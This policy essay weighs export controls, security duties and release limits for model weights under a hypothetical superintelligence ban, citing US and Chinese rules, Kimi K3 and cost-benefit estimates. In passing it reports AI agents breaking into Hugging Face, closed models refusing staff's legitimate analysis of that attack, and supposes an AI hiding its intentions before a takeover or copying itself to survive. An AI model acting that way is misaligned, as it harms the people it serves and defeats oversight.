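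The same rule removed an export control on the weights themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The control dated from January 2025, and officials had announced within months that they would not enforce it. It would not have helped with published copies. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that it covered only closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and excluded any trained with less compute than the most compute-intensive published model. One company's release could therefore have ended the controls on many other companies' closed models.

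The rule also exempted closed models built from published weights if the additional training used no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training, whichever was higher. R1's added stage, at about 5.3%, would have qualified. The exemption was based on the assumption that a modest amount of extra training makes little difference, which may be badly wrong for a model near the threshold.

Governments have more power over a model before it is published. In July, Uren (*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026) reported that Washington and Beijing had both signalled plans to rein in open-weight models, with Beijing apparently considering export restrictions. Thorbecke (*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*) interprets China's later proposal for new export controls as a sign that it could stop the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

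### When control of chips is enough

How far governments can rely on controlling chips depends mainly on how much computation a released model still needs to become superintelligent. If it needs 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 16 chips would take about 1,000 years. Finishing in one year would take about 16,000 chips, and MIRI expects clusters of that size to be registered on the first day. The number of people with a copy would then matter little, provided no state was hiding a large data centre. If the model needs only 10²³ FLOP, thousands of small groups could finish in six months without being monitored.

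Improved methods can turn the first situation into the second. MIRI points out that if the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks equally fast. A cap of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to give the same protection. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which MIRI thinks may be impossible and would be wrong in any case.

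MIRI also proposes restricting research, which is harder to monitor than chips. It suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and protecting whistleblowers. MIRI expects a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret project, but concedes that a few people working with ordinary hardware on a different approach to AI might escape attention.

If running a copy is dangerous by itself, chip control also fails unless governments monitor inference too or switch the chips off. MIRI considered a stricter plan that would dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI decided that monitoring would be enough and would preserve the benefits of safe AI. That judgement depends on stopping AI development before dangerous models exist, and would be much harder to defend if thousands of people already had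 copies of one.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that the world might not need an international agreement if the United States kept its lead through strong chip export controls and very strong security for model weights. The chip controls would slow rivals who train their own models, and the security would stop them from skipping most of that work by stealing one.

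Governments that leave the weights uncontrolled and rely on controlling chips would also have to act early, registering the chips and deciding how to inspect them while the best released models are still well short of superintelligence. If they started looking for chips only when a ban took effect, holders of copies of near-superintelligent models might have up to two years before inspectors had registered every cluster above the cap.

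## Whether a ban needs controls on release and security, and what they would cost

Governments would have less need to hunt for chips if near-threshold models never left their developers. A law to keep them there needs a trigger, a measurable property that brings a model under the law. It also has to list the acts it covers, such as publishing weights, sending them to a partner or hosting them for customers. Finally, it has to set a security standard for weights that stay private and name who decides whether a developer may release a model. The United States adopted a rule on weights in 2025 but abandoned it before companies had to comply. China published a draft in October 2026.

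### The American export rule of January 2025

The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion dealt mostly with chips, but it also contained the first American export controls on model weights. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the controls covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting both pre-training and later training. Exporters needed a licence to send these models' weights to any other country. Officials would normally approve exports to close partners such as Japan and Germany and refuse them elsewhere.

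None of this applied to open-weight models. American export law does not cover published information, and a model that anyone may download counts as published. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, and officials would probably have refused it, but the company could apparently have posted the same weights publicly without a licence.

The trigger would also have risen with the training compute of the best published model. Lawyers' summaries differ on how much extra training a published model could receive before the modified model was controlled. Mondaq's summary gives the allowance described earlier, 10²⁵ operations or 10%, while ArentFox Schiff's gives 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of those used to train the most advanced open model.

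The *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), included a security duty. It let companies from partner countries keep controlled weights at sites in most other countries without a licence if the storage met certain guidelines. But because it was an export rule, it did not require a laboratory that kept its weights in the United States to guard them any better.

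On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it (Reed Smith, *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025), so the rule was never tested.

### Kimi K3 and the disputes of 2026

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights on 27 July. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that it scored 57 on one widely used index, three points below the best closed American model. American officials were soon considering whether to restrict American companies' use of Chinese open models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) mentions proposals to ban models by country of origin or to require labels showing that origin.

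Many companies would have had to change suppliers. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a congressional report from November, which found that 60% of the text Americans sent through OpenRouter in August went to open models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, had built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The report recommended that the United States develop better open models of its own, tighten chip controls and act against distillation.

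Most of this dispute was about depending on China. A ban on use would do little about copies of near-superintelligent models. Kimi K3 would have remained available in other countries, and a group secretly trying to build a superintelligence would be unlikely to obey a rule written for businesses. Dario Amodei made a similar point about terrorists and hackers in Anthropic's July statement.

In early July, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the companies' best models, possibly even by barring public release, according to The Wire China (2026). RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that officials also considered making the theft or leak of a Chinese model a national security offence.

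On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring licences to export advanced AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the draft covers the weights of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the global top ten on certain measures. The ministry cited the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

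The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published an analysis titled *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that month. Open releases are still possible, however. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and new open releases may qualify for "automatic" licences. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, expects the ministry to use these mainly for monitoring. Automatic licences for importing goods into China usually take ten working days. But Colville points out that officials could later use the same procedure to delay or block a release.

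### How each trigger errs

Training compute is the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer knows the planned size of a run before it starts. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, as of 20 October, the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold in both the American rule and the Chinese draft. Kimi K3 was therefore well below the trigger, even though it came close to the best closed models. A lower limit would block models whose release no longer matters. At 10²⁵, OpenAI could not publish GPT-5, even though anyone can already download Kimi K2.6, which scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index.

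China's limit of 2 trillion weights fits its own industry better. Chinese developers have few chips, so they often build very large models that use only a small part of the network for each task, which keeps the operation count low. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models above the limit, including Kimi K3. However, a developer can avoid the rule by stopping at 1.9 trillion weights, or by distilling a larger model into one below the limit and publishing that.

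Capability tests more directly measure what a ban is meant to control. Their main weakness is that later training can greatly change the result, as it did for DeepSeek's V3-Base. Testers can reduce this error by first training the model further themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but they can't use methods that nobody has invented yet. Tests can also block harmless models if they measure an ability as common as writing a convincing lie.

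A ranking has a different problem, because whether it covers a model depends on other models. The Chinese draft counts a model's usage as well as its ability, so a weak model could need a licence because it was cheap and popular. If ten models were close to superintelligence, the eleventh could be almost as dangerous but escape the part of the rule based on ranking.

A government could instead set a minimum delay, for example by letting developers publish a model only a year after a closed model first reached the same level. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year on Epoch's index, open models would stay roughly 15 points behind, and defenders would have a year to prepare. The rule would also delay some harmless models, such as an unusually good translator. It would no longer be enough under a ban on superintelligence, because a year after the leaders stopped just below the threshold,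 anyone could lawfully publish a near-threshold model. A delay therefore has to be combined with a fixed ceiling on the capability of published models.

Combining triggers reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose a model comes under control if it meets any of three triggers, and each of them misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly catches 10% of harmless ones. If the errors are independent, the combination misses

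0.2³ = 0.8%

of dangerous models but catches

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

of harmless ones. These percentages are invented, and real triggers would often miss the same models. Still, a combination makes sense near the threshold, where a missed model can do much more damage than a delayed one.

Security and release rules should probably have different triggers. A decision on release can wait for test results, but a thief may take a model before testing is finished, so a security duty should start with the training run and depend on the run's planned size. It could require RAND's SL3 above one size and SL4 above a larger one.

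### Which acts to cover, and who decides

The most important act to cover is publication, which the American rule left out. The second is any transfer that leaves a complete copy outside the developer's control. The Chinese draft would require a licence to deploy a covered model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through an app or a connection to servers in China. This matches the distinction between possessing a model and having access to it. The draft also exempts "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device, which Colville thinks may mean compressed models on laptops or small servers. Someone could still retrain a compressed copy of a near-threshold model, so a ban would have to leave out this exemption.

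Under the American rule, developers could classify their own models, though they could also ask the government for a ruling. Self-classification is quick and cheap, but it lets the company that gains from the release decide. Because even well-informed evaluators can disagree, as METR and Anthropic did, a law should set the limit well below the dangerous level and have an outside body decide.

### What openness is worth

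Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of 24 July, gives the fullest case against restrictions. Its signatories argue that open weights let firms and universities build on strong models without paying for training, and that competition between hosts keeps prices down. Customers can also keep their data and improvements to themselves. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* gives an example of what can happen when a provider holds customers' data instead. In January 2026 an American judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to news organisations in a copyright case. OpenAI had the conversations because customers had used a model on its servers.

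The signatories concede that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified copies. They respond that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that a few closed systems would be single points of failure. An incident that month supports their argument. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, one of the signatories. When Hugging Face's staff asked closed models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff finished the work on their own servers with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

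Amodei agrees that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and writes that Anthropic has never asked for a ban on all open models. The company wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei doubts that wider access always helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if governments restricted its open competitors, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. Defenders against a superintelligence could be even worse off, because a ban would prevent them from having one of their own.

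Governments outside the United States and China have another reason to want weights. Hindustan Times' *Let's make China work for us, securely* argues that a Chinese model on Indian servers may leave India more independent than an American model abroad, because no foreign government can switch off a model that India hosts. The American restrictions of June 2026, which led Anthropic to shut down two models for everyone, showed this concern to be realistic. According to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, 23 of the 40 language model projects that disclosed their approach in an index of government-backed AI projects used an existing open model for at least part of the work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Japan and Singapore have both funded models built on Chinese weights.

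Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* objects that relying uncritically on Chinese open models replaces one dependency with another. This is true of future versions, which China could withhold, but China can't withdraw a file already on an Indian server. That protects India's access, but it also makes a ban harder to enforce, because foreign regulators can't reach the file either.

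Concentration of power is perhaps the most serious drawback of limiting release. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that open weights could make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". If governments let laboratories keep training near-threshold models but not publish them, a few companies and the officials who supervise them would have abilities that nobody else could match or even examine. Limits on release would not stop a government from secretly giving such a model to its army, which Amodei fears, and could make this easier to hide.

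Some of these benefits do not depend on publishing the strongest models. The industry letter's signatories recommend that companies use cheap, specialised models for most jobs and reserve frontier models for the hardest problems. This implies that much of the economic value would survive a limit that applied only near the threshold. Such a limit is a weaker answer to the arguments about sovereignty and concentration, because they are about who holds the most powerful systems.

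### Scheduled releases

American laboratories want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, proposes granting it on the condition that they publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The institute argues that American open releases are now occasional and voluntary, so developers can't plan around them and choose Chinese models instead.

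A published model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to release, and different enough from the laboratory's best work to avoid revealing its secrets. The institute thinks some models meet all these conditions, but that the range is narrow. The range may also disappear, because each Chinese release raises the level a model must reach to compete, while the level at which release becomes dangerous stays roughly the same or falls as people find better ways to retrain copies. Evaluators could then have to choose between missing the schedule and approving a near-threshold model. The proposal would be compatible with a ban if evaluators could refuse approval without the laboratory being penalized, and if they judged what others could turn a model into as well as what it did in the test.

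### Setting expected deaths against safety research

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, tries to quantify the harms and benefits of release. The author estimates, "with a lot of uncertainty", that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. This is an average over possible outcomes. Most years would have no attack on that scale, and a few might have tens of millions of deaths.

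The calculation starts from COVID-19, which the author says killed about 30 million people. Open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Exactly 0.1% would give

30,000,000 × 0.001 = 30,000 deaths a year,

so the estimate of 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.33%, or some chance of even deadlier pandemics. The result depends heavily on how many moderately competent people want to cause mass death, which nobody knows well. One commenter thought 0.1% was too low, and another noted that terrorists have so far ignored many easier ways of killing large numbers of people.

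The estimate also compares a world with such open models to one that has none and whose closed models have good safeguards. It therefore does not apply in full to every new release. Once one such model is public, releasing a second of equal ability adds much less risk, although no one can undo the first release.

Valuing each life at 1 to 10 million dollars, the author estimates the damage at 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of openness are that large. The author still concludes that release is probably beneficial overall. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study a model's internals and retrain it freely, which may help them learn how to control later systems. Open weights also make the public more aware of what AI can do. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity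 on average, so even a small reduction in that risk would save many lives.

How small is easy to work out. With 8 billion people, an expected loss of 20% comes to 1.6 billion deaths. Release would make up for one year's 100,000 deaths if it reduced the larger figure by

100,000 ÷ 1,600,000,000 = 0.006%,

or about one part in 16,000. Someone who put the expected loss at 0.2% instead would need a reduction a hundred times larger, about 0.6%. Nobody can measure an effect this small, or even be sure that it is a reduction. The author admits that open models could also increase the larger risks, for instance by helping outside researchers make AI more capable.

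A commenter also doubted the benefit for research. They found little sign that safety researchers used the full versions of DeepSeek's V3 or R1, and said researchers mostly worked with much smaller models. If that is right, a government could restrict the largest models and keep most of this benefit. The author accepted that the value was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models over time.

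The essay's conclusion doesn't extend to models near the threshold. The author thinks open release probably becomes harmful once models can speed up AI research significantly, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in autumn 2026, largely because of AI. This suggests that the best closed models may already be near the research threshold, although METR did not measure algorithms separately. The author is also reluctant to campaign for restrictions, partly because companies and governments would probably not want to publish such powerful models anyway. China's talks with its developers give that prediction some support.

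The risk from biological weapons can also be reduced without stopping a release. The essay recommends filtering virology out of the training data and requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders and customers. The author thinks better checks could remove most of the risk at this early level. For a model that improves itself, the only comparable checkpoint anyone has suggested is control of chips.

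### Waiting for a first visible harm

Alexander would rather wait to restrict open weights until they have done visible damage. In his August essay on Astral Codex Ten, he argues that the public hates to prepare for disasters but reacts strongly, even excessively, after the first one. He thinks supporters of open weights are so numerous and convinced that safety advocates who fought them now would use up their political influence and lose. He expects criminals to hack companies with open models, cause billions of dollars in damage and provoke a ban long before the internet collapses.

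Alexander applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Before AI makes attackers a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective, and an attack that kills two people instead of one would be enough to alarm governments. His own strongest counterargument is that such attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so there may be no attack between the two stages. But he thinks AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking would attract attention in any case.

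The trouble is that a ban passed after the first harm can only stop later releases. Everyone who has the model that did the damage keeps it, along with any stronger models that developers published while governments were deciding. Suppose the first serious harm comes d years after the release of the model responsible, a law takes another l years, and the best open models gain r points a year. When the law takes effect, the strongest public copy will be ahead of the harmful model by

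r × (d + l) points.

If models improve by 15 points a year, and it takes six months for the harm to occur and another year to pass a law, they improve by 22.5 points in that time, nearly three times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress were 1.9 times as fast, they would improve by almost 43 points. Waiting works only if the first harm comes from a model at least that far below the dangerous level. The margin has to be even larger because better methods would keep improving the copies after the law passed.

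Developers may also hurry to publish large models before controls take effect. ChinaTalk notes that China's draft gives companies a reason to do so, because the restrictions do not cover what is already public. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that runs models more efficiently. The rules might have covered it, though the timing may be a coincidence. The ministry had at least required exports to be registered from the first day, so it has a record of what leaves the country while it decides on the final rules.

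Governments might also draw the wrong conclusion from a first harm. After a large theft by hackers, they would probably restrict models that are good at hacking, but could still allow a model that is good at designing other models. The industry letter in favour of open weights appeared within days of the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, which involved closed models.

Alexander's argument is about criminals. He says it does not apply to a takeover by superintelligence, because a clever enough AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. Someone who improves a copied model in secret has the same reason to avoid attention, so there may be no smaller disaster to learn from first. Even so, Alexander is right that an early campaign against all open models would have serious downsides and might fail. A law that applied only above a high level of capability would meet less resistance, because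 most companies could publish as before. Governments could also pass it before they needed it.

### Security alone, release limits, or a general halt

Requiring laboratories to guard their weights is the least burdensome way to protect a ban. Users of open models would lose nothing, and the companies already have commercial reasons to prevent theft. But if security were the only requirement, a laboratory would be punished for letting its weights be stolen, while a competitor could lawfully post comparable ones online. Security would be enough only if every developer of a near-threshold model chose to keep it closed.

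Limits on release deal with this gap, and the two measures work much better together. In the earlier example with five laboratories, the chance of at least one theft in three years was 54% with ordinary security and 14% with strict security. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that somebody publishes a near-threshold model in that time, and that release limits would reduce it to 10%. The chance that uncontrolled copies exist is then

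| Measures | Chance of an uncontrolled copy |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Strict security only | 57% |
| Release limits only | 58% |
| Both | 23% |

The percentages are again invented and assume that theft and publication are independent. But preventing one achieves little if copies can still easily get out through the other.

Release limits would have to include China, where most of the strongest open models come from. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little, because few people have enough chips to misuse them on a large scale, and the United States, which has enough, already has better models. That reasoning would no longer hold under a ban that kept American laboratories below the threshold. Some Chinese scholars already favour limits. Chen Bing of Nankai University has proposed filing requirements for basic models, security reviews for frontier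 models and, in principle, no open release for those that affect national security. This is close to the tiered system that Özcan and colleagues recommend. Amodei thinks China might join in testing models for biological dangers, since it would suffer from an attack too. Agreement on AI research abilities would be harder because both countries are competing for them.

A general halt, like the one in MIRI's draft agreement, would make separate release rules much less important, because there would be no new near-threshold models to publish or steal. It would also avoid part of the concentration problem, since closed laboratories would have to stop too and could not move further ahead of everyone else. Alexander says safety advocates may support good policies that happen to harm open weights, as long as they admit the harm, and a halt could be one such policy.

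However, the harm would be considerable. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid new models, open or closed, trained with even a fifth of the compute used for Kimi K2.5, and the world would lose whatever medicine, science and cheap software they might have produced. Release limits near the threshold do far less harm if they work.

A halt would also need rules for the model weights that already exist when it begins. Anthropic has unreleased models, and other laboratories presumably do too. An order to stop training would not by itself prevent a company from publishing its last model, and thieves would have more reason to steal a model that nobody could lawfully replace. Governments would therefore have to forbid the release of these models and make sure laboratories guarded them throughout the halt.
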